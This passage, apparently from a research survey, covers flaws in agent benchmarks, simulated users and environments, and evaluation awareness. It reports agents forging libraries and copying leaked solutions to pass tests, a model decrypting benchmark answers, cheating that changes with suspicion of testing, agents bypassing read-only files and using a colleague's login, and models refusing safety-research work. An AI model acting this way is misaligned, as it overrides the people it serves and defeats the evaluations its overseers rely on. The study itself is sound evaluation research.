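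The work took 23 engineers a total of 404 hours, or about two hours for each of the 200 tasks that the final audits had flagged. The engineers corrected instructions but didn't rewrite the tests to fit them, and they discarded most tasks with faulty tests. For each corrected instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution then had to write a program that passed the tests, using only that instruction.

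After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solved 87.2%. Some of the benchmark's earlier difficulty had clearly come from its faults. The researchers examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every earlier agent setup had failed 18 of them, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. But the repairs also made the tasks less like real requests. Many repairs add an exact name, value or order that the tests require but that a colleague asking for the same change might never specify.

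### Leaked solutions

An agent can also pass a sound task by finding or remembering the answer. The solutions to SWE-bench problems are online. During the work on V2, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks. When they blocked GitHub, the model passed only 237 of those tasks, a loss equal to 16% of the 731 tasks. They also cite a separate repair, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because models copied solutions from the programs' change histories.

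Cutting off the internet prevents this kind of copying, but agents may cheat in other ways. When some agents couldn't download a software library, they forged one outside the code they were supposed to change. Their solutions passed in their own environments but failed when the researchers applied only the submitted changes to a clean copy. V2 therefore scores every solution in a fresh container. A forgery inside the submitted code can still pass, so the team also inspects the code for signs of forgery.

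Running a model in a clean container doesn't remove what it learned in training. To test whether models had learned SWE-bench Verified problems this way, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting whose name the description didn't state, and GPT-5.2 recalled the name from a program's release notes.

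The high scores on SWE-bench Verified fit this explanation. If 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, an agent that solves all the others but none of these scores 83.6%. Claude Fable 5 scored about 95%, so it also passed at least 57 of the 82. It may have inferred some of the missing requirements from the surrounding code, but memorization probably helped with others. The same probe found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But the Pro solutions are older than the models in the V2 tests, so memorization can't be ruled out there either.

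### Publishing tasks and keeping them useful

Publishing a task lets outsiders check it, but developers can then train on it. Auditors could find the faults in SWE-Bench Pro because 731 of its tasks are public, along with their tests and solutions. They can't inspect the 858 tasks in its held-out set, which come from a similar process and may have a similar share of faults. Scores on the held-out set would be the least affected by memorization but also the hardest to verify.

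Comparing public with held-out scores can reveal memorization only if the effect is large. For an agent that solves about half of each set, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about five percentage points between 731 public and 858 hidden tasks. An agent may also do better on the public tasks because repairs have made their instructions clearer, unless the makers repair the hidden tasks in the same way.

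OpenAI suggests protecting published tasks with passwords and canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text that developers can use to filter a benchmark out of their training data. Both measures depend on developers' cooperation. OpenAI also favors tasks that experts write privately, as in GDPval. Such tasks are less likely to leak, but academic researchers can't use them in new experiments unless the owner grants access.

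Another approach is to keep replacing the tasks. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench collect recent problems from public code repositories, so a model is less likely to have seen the solutions in training. Few fields other than programming have such a steady supply of new problems. New tasks also bring new faults, so auditing has to continue as they are added.

Memorization of leaked material can badly distort an estimate of how well a model handles unfamiliar work. It matters less when researchers compare harnesses using one model, since the model has memorized the same material in every run. On the repaired CORE-Bench, where the best agents score near 100%, Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex harness and 51% in the benchmark's own harness.

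## Comparing built environments and simulated users with real ones

A task can have a sound verifier and still be unlike the work it is meant to represent. Audits rarely reveal this, because they mostly check whether a benchmark scores its own tasks correctly. A more direct test is to replace one artificial part of a task with a real one, keep everything else the same, and see whether the scores change. In 2026, researchers did this with the files that agents work with and the users they talk to.

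### A company's files or an expert's selection

Task builders often choose which files the agent gets. For the October expense claims, they might supply the claims, the receipts, the card statement and the current policy, but leave out last year's policy and everything else in the shared folders. A real employee would have to find the right documents among all of these. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) measures how much this difference matters.

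PharmaCo is a fictional company built from records donated by a real pharmaceutical company. An agent takes the place of a specific employee on a given date and sees only what that employee could have seen, which for some positions is 775 files. Two experts, each with over ten years in the industry, turned real events from the donor company's history into tasks. They merged their versions into a set of eight tasks with 72 scoring criteria. Each expert also picked the files an agent would need for each task, typically about nine.

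Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol then did every task, sometimes with material an expert had selected and sometimes with everything the employee could see. The instructions and scoring stayed the same across all 192 runs.

| | Expert's selection | Everything the employee could see |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Cases in which the agent read the necessary evidence | 90.4% | 72.8% |
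| Criteria passed when it had read the evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| Files and records read per run | 15.2 | 28.6 |

The agents did worse with the full set of files mainly because they missed documents. When they found the evidence, they used it about equally well in both conditions.

An expert's selection can also make a task harder. On one task that involved defending a validation, agents scored 13 points lower with the selected files, though they found the listed evidence just as often. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts had left out related records that help make sense of the evidence.

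The experts' selections also narrowed the gap between agents. Opus led Grok by 14.2 points with the full set of files and by 7.7 with the selected files, although the overall ranking of the three agents didn't change. A benchmark that supplies reference files, as GDPval does, may therefore understate the advantage of an agent that is good at searching.

Hua and Lian also report that pass rates on the same task differed by 6.6 points on average between the two experts' selections. They conclude that the choice of expert matters, but this figure is weak evidence for it. The experts picked identical files for three of the eight tasks, and one of those, a shelf-life assessment, had the largest difference, 13.3 points, or four verdicts out of 30. The choice of files can't explain that difference. If verdicts were independent, chance would produce an average difference of six or seven points with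 this few runs. Better evidence comes from a check before the experiment, which found that one expert had left out a document needed for all 14 criteria of a task. The expert added it before the runs began.

The experiment shows that selecting files can raise scores, but eight tasks from one company are too few to estimate by how much in general. The 95% interval for the 8.7-point difference in pass rates runs from 1.0 to 15.6 points. The selections helped on seven of the eight tasks, and the difference stayed between 6.4 and 11.8 points when the researchers left out any one task. But pharmaceutical companies have unusually many long documents, and the experts selected only about 1% of the available files, so a larger selection might have had a smaller effect. PharmaCo is also a reconstruction, so the experiment doesn't show how the agents would have done inside the original company.

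### How a user simulator works

A user simulator is a model working from a private brief that describes who the user is, what they want and what they know. In one τ-bench task, for example, the customer wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The harness passes messages between the simulator and the agent until the simulator ends the conversation. The agent never sees the brief, so it has to ask for whatever the customer doesn't mention. A person who takes the simulator's place gets the same brief and types the customer's messages in a chat window.

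The people in such experiments are still playing a part. They have no flight to catch or money at stake, so they may be more patient or less careful than real customers.

### Success with people and with simulators

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 people in the United States played the τ-bench customers, with three conversations per task. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, reaching 77.8% with one of them, the highest rate among the 31 simulators.

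The agent's success rate also varied between separate groups of people, by about 8 points on average for tasks of similar difficulty. The general-purpose simulators in the main results differed from people by 10 to 17 points. By this measure, the best simulators therefore differed from a group of people not much more than another group would have.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated customers can make an agent's success rate either too low or too high. They ran GPT-4o as both agent and customer five times on each τ-bench retail task, then chose 18 tasks ranging from ones the agent never completed to ones it always did. With American participants as customers, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the 50% average that the selection implies for simulated customers. But with these participants it succeeded 30.8% of the time on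 tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of five simulated runs.

Part of the improvement on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. An agent that completes a task 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing it five times in a row, so agents may have failed some of the "impossible" tasks only through bad luck. This effect explains less of the drop on the moderately difficult tasks.

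The agent's success also depended on who the customer was. It succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. A benchmark with one standard simulated customer would not show this difference.

Results can also change with the model that plays the user. Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent fixed and measured a success rate of 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), an agent's pass rate on 60 tasks ranged from 26.7% to 40.0% across four user simulators. The effect was smaller in *AppWorld-UL* (2026), where an agent scored 39.2% with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5% with GPT-5. Published scores are therefore hard to compare unless the tests used the same simulator.

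Simulated users may work better when the user's role is narrow. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that guide a person through household tasks in a 3D simulation. On 36 tasks, pass rates with three human participants were close to those with a model in the human's place. The model was instructed to follow the assistant's guidance and not its own intentions, which left little room for the habits that make real users difficult.

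### What simulated users leave out

The τ-bench conversations show some of these habits. The table compares people with GPT-4o playing the same customers.

| Share of the customer's messages that... | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

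In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if available, an order number. A participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. The conversation took eight turns with the participant and three with GPT-4o. In another task, the agent retrieved the wrong booking. The participant repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologized and agreed to add bags to a different booking.

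These differences affect which failures a test finds. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. The agent alone was at fault in 24.5% of the failures with people and 48.9% of those with simulated users, while the user alone was at fault in 62.2% and 40.0%. A developer who tested only with simulated users would therefore see too few cases in which a customer misunderstands something or completes only part of a request.

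Simulated users can also do part of the agent's job. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to replay 351 real sessions in which people had asked agents to make things such as web applications and designs. One real user complained that a program was "just like not updating". The simulated version of this user named the faulty line of code and explained how to fix it. One simulator's messages contained code about three and a half times as often as real users' messages did.

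Simulated users may also approve work that an agent hasn't done. In another replay, the user wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent made the image files, while another only wrote prompts that the user could paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

Judging replies one at a time can miss such problems. *AppWorld-UL* reviewed 312 simulated replies and found only four that were wrong. But a reply can be reasonable by itself even if few real users would be so clear and cooperative in every message.

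### Attempts to make simulators more realistic

Telling a model to behave more like a person can backfire. In a 50-task trial, the 451-person study instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after mistakes. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and the agent's success rates moved further from those with human customers. Four existing models trained specifically to imitate users or human behavior didn't solve the problem either. The agent did worse with them than with people, probably because the models followed their briefs poorly.

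*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) presents a more elaborate method, in which a program repeatedly revises the simulated users' personalities and keeps versions that resemble people in recorded conversations. Annotators judged the resulting users to be human 80.4% of the time, nearly twice the rate for standard simulators.

*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared several simulation methods against 483 human conversations on τ²-bench. The methods that produced the most humanlike dialogue did not always reproduce the agent's successes and failures with real people. *CRAB-Bench* (2026) reports that a simulator designed to be more humanlike reduced agents' pass rates by 19% to 57%. Without a comparison with real users, such a drop could mean that the new simulator is more realistic or just that it is harder to work with.

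The methods for checking simulators have gaps too. Zhou and colleagues introduced ten faults into a simulator, such as approving broken work or favoring one agent. None of four existing sets of checks caught more than six, and none caught the favoritism. Their own checks caught all ten, but the researchers had also designed the faults.

They also tested whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as real users do. Nine agents form 36 pairs, and the best of six simulators ordered 30 of them the same way as real users' reactions. The simulator with the highest overall score for realism and usefulness matched on 26. Simulators can therefore give a rough ranking of agents, but they are less reliable for estimating how often an agent will satisfy real users.

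### Realism and repeatability

Using real people makes a test more realistic but harder to repeat. They cost money each time, and someone who has already done a task knows what to expect. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends that researchers use simulated users for broad comparisons of agents, then have real people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each field. If the agents rank differently with real people, the simulated results aren't a safe guide to performance with real users.

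Environments involve a similar trade-off. Live services change, which can break tasks, as happened with 13 browser tasks in the original OSWorld. Frozen copies stay the same while the real services get new menus, rules and security checks, so success on a copy gradually becomes weaker evidence about current work. Hua and Lian rebuilt PharmaCo three times and confirmed that every file was identical, but nobody but the agent changed the files during a run. If the October task worked this way, the finance manager's late message about hotel limits could not arrive.

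Privacy law restricts what data researchers can use in either kind of environment. A finance department's mailbox, for example, contains names, bank details and travel dates. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, researchers need a legal basis to process such data, including to publish them or give them to an agent. Anonymous data are exempt, but removing names may not be enough when a date and a destination can identify a traveler.

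Rewriting records reduces this risk, but it can also remove the odd details that make real files difficult. Hua and Lian rewrote PharmaCo's records so that none would match a real product, filing or person, but they have released only the results, the analysis code and a small fictional company. Other researchers can therefore reuse the method but can't repeat the experiment.

Using public records avoids some of these problems. Hua and Lian also rebuilt a cancer-drug company from public documents, stopping just before its drug's approval was announced. The agent sees only the earlier documents, and the later ones can be used for scoring. But a model may have learned the outcome in training, so this method works best for events that happened after its training data ends.

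### Finding tasks in real files

Another approach is to start from public files and work out what task could connect them. *WorkBorne* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) automates this. A search agent takes a description of a kind of work and collects related files from the web, such as code, data and documentation. A model then chooses a suitable profession and selects some files as the starting material and others as examples of what the finished work should look like. It infers what someone would have to do to get from one to the other. Other agents check that the task is feasible and takes several steps, then write the instruction, set up the files and draft a scoring rubric.

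In one example, the starting material is a software library that schedules reviews for learners, the target is a flashcard application, and the task is to adapt the library so that the application shows each card at the right time. The researchers produced 7,882 tasks this way, with an average of 350 files each. They copied 98.8% of the files directly from the collected material, so the environments have much of the clutter of real projects without using private records.

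WorkBorne's tasks are less certain to reflect real work than SWE-bench's, which come from changes that programmers made. WorkBorne infers a connection between files that may have come from unrelated projects, so perhaps nobody ever needed to combine that library with that application.

The researchers built the tasks mainly to train agents. Training on recordings of successful runs raised a Qwen model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 43.1% to 61.8%. This shows that agents can learn useful skills from the tasks, but not that the tasks resemble work people are paid to do. To test the resemblance, researchers could mix the built tasks with tasks from real projects and ask professionals to tell them apart, or check whether agents rank in the same order on both kinds of task.

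## Whether models can tell a test from real use

A model may notice that an office is simulated even when the work is the same as in a real one. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize, or its tendency to suspect, that it is in a test. If a model acts differently when it suspects a test, researchers can't assume from its trajectories on a task set that it would behave the same way with real users.

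A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, or worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. It may also hold back its abilities or use what it knows about a benchmark to cheat. Public datasets are especially exposed to such cheating. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, in which the model recognized the test and decrypted its answers. Encrypting the answers to a public task set therefore doesn't reliably protect them.

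### Whether recognition changes behavior

Models that suspect a test don't always behave better. In *CheatBench* (2026), agents that said they suspected an honesty test cheated 74.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% for the other agents. An obvious shortcut may both arouse suspicion and make cheating easy, so the suspicion itself may have had no effect. *Trilemma* (2026) put agents in situations where honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task conflict. Agents that suspected a test were about as deceptive as the rest, but there were only 41 of them, too few to detect a modest effect.

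Researchers can learn more by changing a model's suspicion that it is being tested, but these results also conflict. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues changed how often models acted covertly by adding or removing remarks about testing in the models' reasoning. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to the reasoning of models with downloadable weights and found at most small effects on their answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, although it studied behavior in depth in just one model.

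In a quick experiment from November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found a much larger effect. The author added a sentence to a task that offers a chance to cheat, telling the agent that it was in a benchmark of agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the added sentence may have acted as a warning as well as information.

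If the effect is real, even the 34% could underestimate how often Fable 5.2 would cheat outside a test. Suppose the model recognized the test on its own in half of the runs without the added sentence, and cheated in 7% of those. To reach 34% overall, it would need to have cheated in 61% of the other half.

### How researchers measure recognition

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count the transcripts in which a model mentions that it may be in a test. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026), the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

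Counting how often a model mentions a possible test gives only a minimum, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. The count also depends on how much of the model's reasoning researchers can read. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering and 26.5% when it didn't. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning. Models also often raised the possibility and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real, so a mention doesn't always reflect a belief.

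Another method is to show a model a finished transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. It scored each model by AUROC, roughly the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family did best.

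Asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test may raise its estimate that any transcript does. AUROC corrects for this if the estimate rises equally for test and real transcripts, because it depends only on how the transcripts are ranked. It can't correct for a model that hides what it has recognized. These scores also measure only whether a model can identify a test when asked, and the same model may never consider the possibility while working on a task.

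A model's answer also depends on how the question is worded. GPT-5.4 almost never classified transcripts from GDPval and a small version of SWE-bench as tests when asked about the motive behind the request, but it usually did when asked about the transcripts' origin. Both answers make sense, since these tasks are based on real work but reached the model through a benchmark.

The choice of transcripts can distort the result too. All the judges in one comparison rated real transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more lifelike than those by other models, so a set of real transcripts mostly from Claude would make tests easier to pick out. Only 24% of the test transcripts came from agents' work, versus 44% of the real ones, so a model could get part of its score by associating short questions with tests.

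*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) compares transcripts in pairs instead. A judge model reads one transcript from a test and one from real use, then decides which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test transcript. A judge that can't tell them apart would pick it about half the time. Comparing pairs avoids the poor calibration that models show when they rate transcripts one at a time. Sonnet 4.5, for example, sometimes confidently labeled real coding sessions as tests.

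The win rate depends on the real transcripts used for comparison. If these are all mundane, a judge can pick out the test because it is more dramatic, without noticing anything fake. Sonnet 4.5 rated even real harmful conversations as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. Kissane and colleagues compared each test with only 25 or 30 transcripts, drawn from the first author's use of the coding agent Claude Code and from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots.

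A high win rate may also reflect a weak judge. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), each model judged audits of itself by Petri, a tool in which an auditing model invents the scenario and plays the user. Ordinary Petri audits had a win rate of 66% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as both target and judge, and 3% with the more capable Opus 4.7 in both roles.

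Researchers who can inspect a model's internal activity can also look for signs that it recognizes a test without saying so in its text. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers used this activity to distinguish tests from real use in every model examined. Anthropic uses a related method on its own models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that the company found recognition had shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. However, cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how the model's behavior changed, or in which direction. For an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported only modest effects on behavior. Outsiders can use such methods only on models with downloadable weights.

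### Re-creating real coding sessions

A model may suspect that it is being tested because of the task or the environment. In the October expense claims, the task would look suspicious if the agent's login let it approve its own manager's claims, and the environment would look suspicious if the bank portal contained only the transaction the agent needs.

A model may suspect that it is being tested because the task is unusual or because the environment looks simulated. An unusual task that also occurs in real use should raise the same suspicion there, so the test may still be a fair sample of the model's behavior. Clues in a simulated environment appear only in tests, so Souly and colleagues looked for a way to measure the effect of the environment alone.

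The researchers started with real sessions in which staff at the UK AI Security Institute had used Claude Code. A language model summarized each session as a task. Petri's auditing model then simulated the user and the results of tool calls while another model did the task again. To make this environment realistic, the researchers inspected the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic and copied Claude Code's tools and its way of managing context. Since the real and simulated sessions had the same tasks, a judge would have to tell them apart mainly by the environment.

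The Claude models that judged the pairs mostly couldn't tell which session was simulated. A pre-release version of Opus 4.5 did best, identifying the simulated session in 62% of pairs, and most did worse than chance. These results suggest that few obvious clues remained, although a result well below chance would mean that a judge had noticed a difference and misread it.

The researchers then used the same environment for scenarios that gave models a reason to sabotage safety research. In some, a model had to help reduce self-preservation in a successor or in itself. The improved environment still helped, since Sonnet 4.5 rated its sabotage sessions less test-like than those from the original Petri in 74% of pairs. But the task itself remained a strong clue, and all the judges rated these sessions as more test-like than the real ones, often citing the high stakes.

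Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by the four models they tested, but a model that sabotages research only when confident that nobody is watching could have produced the same result. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research in the test scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 also refused in real work, when a researcher asked it to format descriptions of those scenarios.

Newer models seem better at telling simulations from real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues re-created 50 real Claude Code sessions from their opening messages and asked models to compare each with the original. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 identified the re-creation more than 80% of the time, whichever single method the researchers used to make it more realistic. The sessions and simulations differed from those in the UK study, but the contrast suggests that researchers should measure a test's realism again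 for each new model.

The UK institute's sessions are internal, so outsiders would need to repeat the experiment with their own sessions. A university group that uses coding agents could collect suitable ones from consenting staff.

### Making tests harder to recognize

Researchers have tried several ways of making tests more realistic. The win rates in the table come from different judges, tasks and comparison transcripts, so gains can't be compared directly across rows.

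| Method | Realism win rate | Real data needed | Available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real prompts, tools and code, by Kissane and colleagues | From 4.6% to 32.8% | System prompts, tool definitions and codebases | Petri includes the feature; public code can serve as material |
| More computation per action, by Ahlqvist and colleagues | From 10% to 26% on Sonnet 4.6; from 1% to 6% on GPT-5.5 | None to run it; real transcripts to measure the gain | Code and 20 WildChat conversations are public |
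| A real harness, also by Ahlqvist and colleagues | From 9% to 21% on Sonnet 4.6; from 0.1% to 3% on GPT-5.5 | A working harness such as Claude Code | Code is public; donated Claude Code sessions are not |
| LURE, by Ivanov and Africa | Close to genuine conversations, according to Ahlqvist and colleagues | Recorded agent sessions | Public coding sessions could serve |
| Continuing real sessions | 42%, compared with 43% for the original sessions | Recorded agent sessions | The sessions used are public |

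Kissane and colleagues gave the auditing model a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. They tested this approach on five kinds of debugging task with a test that the agent could not pass and was not allowed to change. One task could use a real bug in Matplotlib, a public program for drawing charts. When the library had less relevant code, realism fell only slightly.

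The method worked poorly on a more dramatic scenario, in which a model learned that it faced shutdown and could prevent it. Even with the library, the win rate was close to zero. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the library raised it to 19.3%. Here too, the task seems to have aroused more suspicion than the environment did.

Greater realism didn't significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the debugging tasks. The model may cheat equally often whether or not it suspects a test, or the improved tests may not have been realistic enough to reveal a difference, since the judge still recognized about two-thirds of them as tests.

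Ahlqvist and colleagues used more computation for each of the auditing model's actions. The auditor drafted four versions of its next message or tool result. A copy of the model under test criticized each version, the auditor revised it, and they repeated this once. The copy then compared the versions in pairs until one remained. Across 149 scenarios, this raised the win rate for all four models tested, but for Opus 4.8 it reached only 7%.

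The more realistic audits also revealed different kinds of misconduct. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as e-mailing a regulator. These audits combined clear evidence of wrongdoing, a blunt order to ignore it and nobody else to contact. The revised audits lacked that combination, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns internally. Sonnet 4.6, however, more often went along with harmful requests that arose gradually within routine work. Contrived scenarios can therefore be misleading about both the type and amount of misconduct to expect.

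The revisions made audits drift from their original instructions, and this shift in subject may explain some of the change. On a scale from 0 to 1, adherence fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5. But the gains in realism persisted in audits that stayed close to their instructions. A copy of the tested model also helped design the test, which could let a deceptive model steer the audit, though the researchers saw no sign of this.

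They also ran models inside harnesses people use, so the system prompt and tool definitions were real. This helped Sonnet 4.6 most. The other four models gained at most three percentage points, but combining the real harness with the extra computation did better than either alone.

Another approach starts from recorded sessions, so most of the material is real. LURE, which Ivanov and Africa presented in 2026, replays an agent's real session and then adds a single test request. In the expenses example, it could replay a session in which the agent checked receipts, then add a message asking it to approve a claim above its limit. OpenAI uses a related method on its users' conversations, which outsiders can't obtain.

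A single request can show only an agent's immediate response, so Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, continued real sessions for up to three exchanges. They took 100 Claude Code sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, and had a language model choose a natural point to cut each one. An auditing model then wrote the user's next messages and the results of tool calls, steering the agent toward one of three situations: the user only asked questions, the agent could access a colleague's login, or a file the agent needed to edit was read-only.

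With three agents, this produced 900 audits. In a sample of 90, the continued sessions were almost exactly as convincing as the originals, while scenarios that the auditor built from scratch had a win rate of 29%. Agents suggested that they might be in a test in five of the 900 audits, but never asserted it. A scan of the 100 original sessions found one similar suggestion.

This is encouraging evidence for a method that needs only public data, but the judge may have been too easy to convince. DeepSeek V4 Flash both wrote the continuations and judged them. It picked the built-from-scratch scenarios 29% of the time, while the judges in Ahlqvist and colleagues' main experiment picked ordinary Petri audits between 1% and 14% of the time. A more capable judge might also find the continuations less convincing. Every session began with work by Claude, and none of the three agents was a Claude model,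 so an agent might notice that another model had written its earlier messages. The scan for suspicions didn't check for this.

The audits did find clear differences in conduct. With no rule about read-only files, agents bypassed the protection in 87% to 94% of sessions, perhaps because they thought it was a fault. When the project's instructions forbade this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never bypassed it, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 sessions.

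### Missed opportunities to misbehave

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios to be more realistic and added a classifier that sends implausible actions back to the auditor for revision. Together, these changes reduced Claude models' stated suspicion that they were being tested by a median of 47.3%. Anthropic expected unstated recognition of tests to fall too, but had no firm evidence of how much. Making a scenario more realistic can also make its temptation harder for the model to find.

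Several models also took less unrequested initiative in the new version. In the transcripts, some models appeared to have missed or ignored the opportunities, which were now less conspicuous, so the decrease may not mean that they behaved better.

For example, suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the runs in which it notices an opportunity to do so. If it notices every opportunity in the old scenarios but only half in the new ones, its measured rate of misbehavior falls from 20% to 10%, even though it is just as likely to misbehave when it notices an opportunity.

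Lim and Neo had the same problem with the colleague's login. Agents used it in only 1% to 6% of sessions, but some agents never ran a command that would have revealed it. The auditor could have put the login in plain view, but that would have made the session less natural.

Researchers can distinguish agents that chose not to misbehave from those that never had the chance by also reporting misconduct among only the runs that reached the opportunity, as OpenAgentSafety does. Lindner and colleagues found that measured sabotage by Google's Gemini agents fell almost to zero with more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave. To interpret that result, readers need to know how many agents had a chance to commit sabotage and didn't take it.

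## Published recordings of benchmark runs

Researchers have to read what an agent did to tell whether it declined a chance to misbehave or never noticed it. Many benchmark builders now publish recordings of agent runs, called trajectories, which anyone can study without paying to run agents. Roth and colleagues' runs on Terminal-Bench tasks cost about $1.12 each. At that price, the 213,796 usable recordings in a compilation from September 2026 would have cost about $240,000 to produce.

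Researchers mostly use recordings to classify failures, compare how models work, and train or test monitors. Recordings can also provide knowledge about an environment. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests memory systems by giving them up to 500 recordings of web agents and asking 451 questions about the websites. Many of the answers appear only in failed runs. The best memory system answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 14% for the best model in a preliminary test without the recordings.

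### A compilation of 345,667 recordings

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collected 345,667 trajectories from 21 benchmarks. Some came from official leaderboards, and others from outside contributors or independent reruns. The final sample has 27,803 trajectories from 80 models and 50 harnesses.

Most of the recordings the researchers excluded were not defective. The first round of checks removed 131,871, but almost half of those came from models outside the study, such as versions trained for one kind of task. Another 18,294 contained only a result, and about 43,000 were too short to analyze. That left 213,796 recordings. The researchers later kept at most 30 for each combination of model, harness and kind of task, which removed 151,944 recordings that someone with a different question could still use.

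| Source | Kind of work | Recordings collected | Kept in the sample | Models in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Research questions | 65,915 | 90 | 3 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Science, software, dialogue, research questions, web | 58,095 | 4,876 | 22 |
| APIFlow-Bench | Tool use | 56,037 | 570 | 19 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, community runs | Mostly command-line work | 52,272 | 11,254 | 31 |
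| Terminal-Bench 2.0, official runs | Mostly command-line work | 10,680 | 3,042 | 12 |
| TheAgentCompany | Office work | 2,707 | 330 | 10 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Desktop work | 1,430 | 180 | 6 |

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard publishes full trajectories along with its results. Its recordings in the sample cover 13 harnesses and at least 163 combinations of model, harness and kind of task, given the limit of 30 runs per combination. This variety helps researchers work out whether a behavior comes from the model or the harness. There are more GAIA recordings, but the 90 in the sample come from three models in one harness.

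The sample is also uneven. The two sets of Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs make up 51% of it, and that benchmark has only 89 tasks. About 2% of the sample is office or desktop work. The roughly 4,100 original recordings from TheAgentCompany and OSWorld 2.0 are a better source for tasks like the October expense claims.

### Comparing how models work

Zhao and colleagues examined whether models have working styles that persist across tasks. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, labeled each of 947,383 agent steps by activity, such as planning, retrieving information or checking a result. A separate program counted different kinds of words. From these labels and counts, the researchers calculated 318 measures, adjusted them for the average effects of task and harness, and kept 79 that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different between models.

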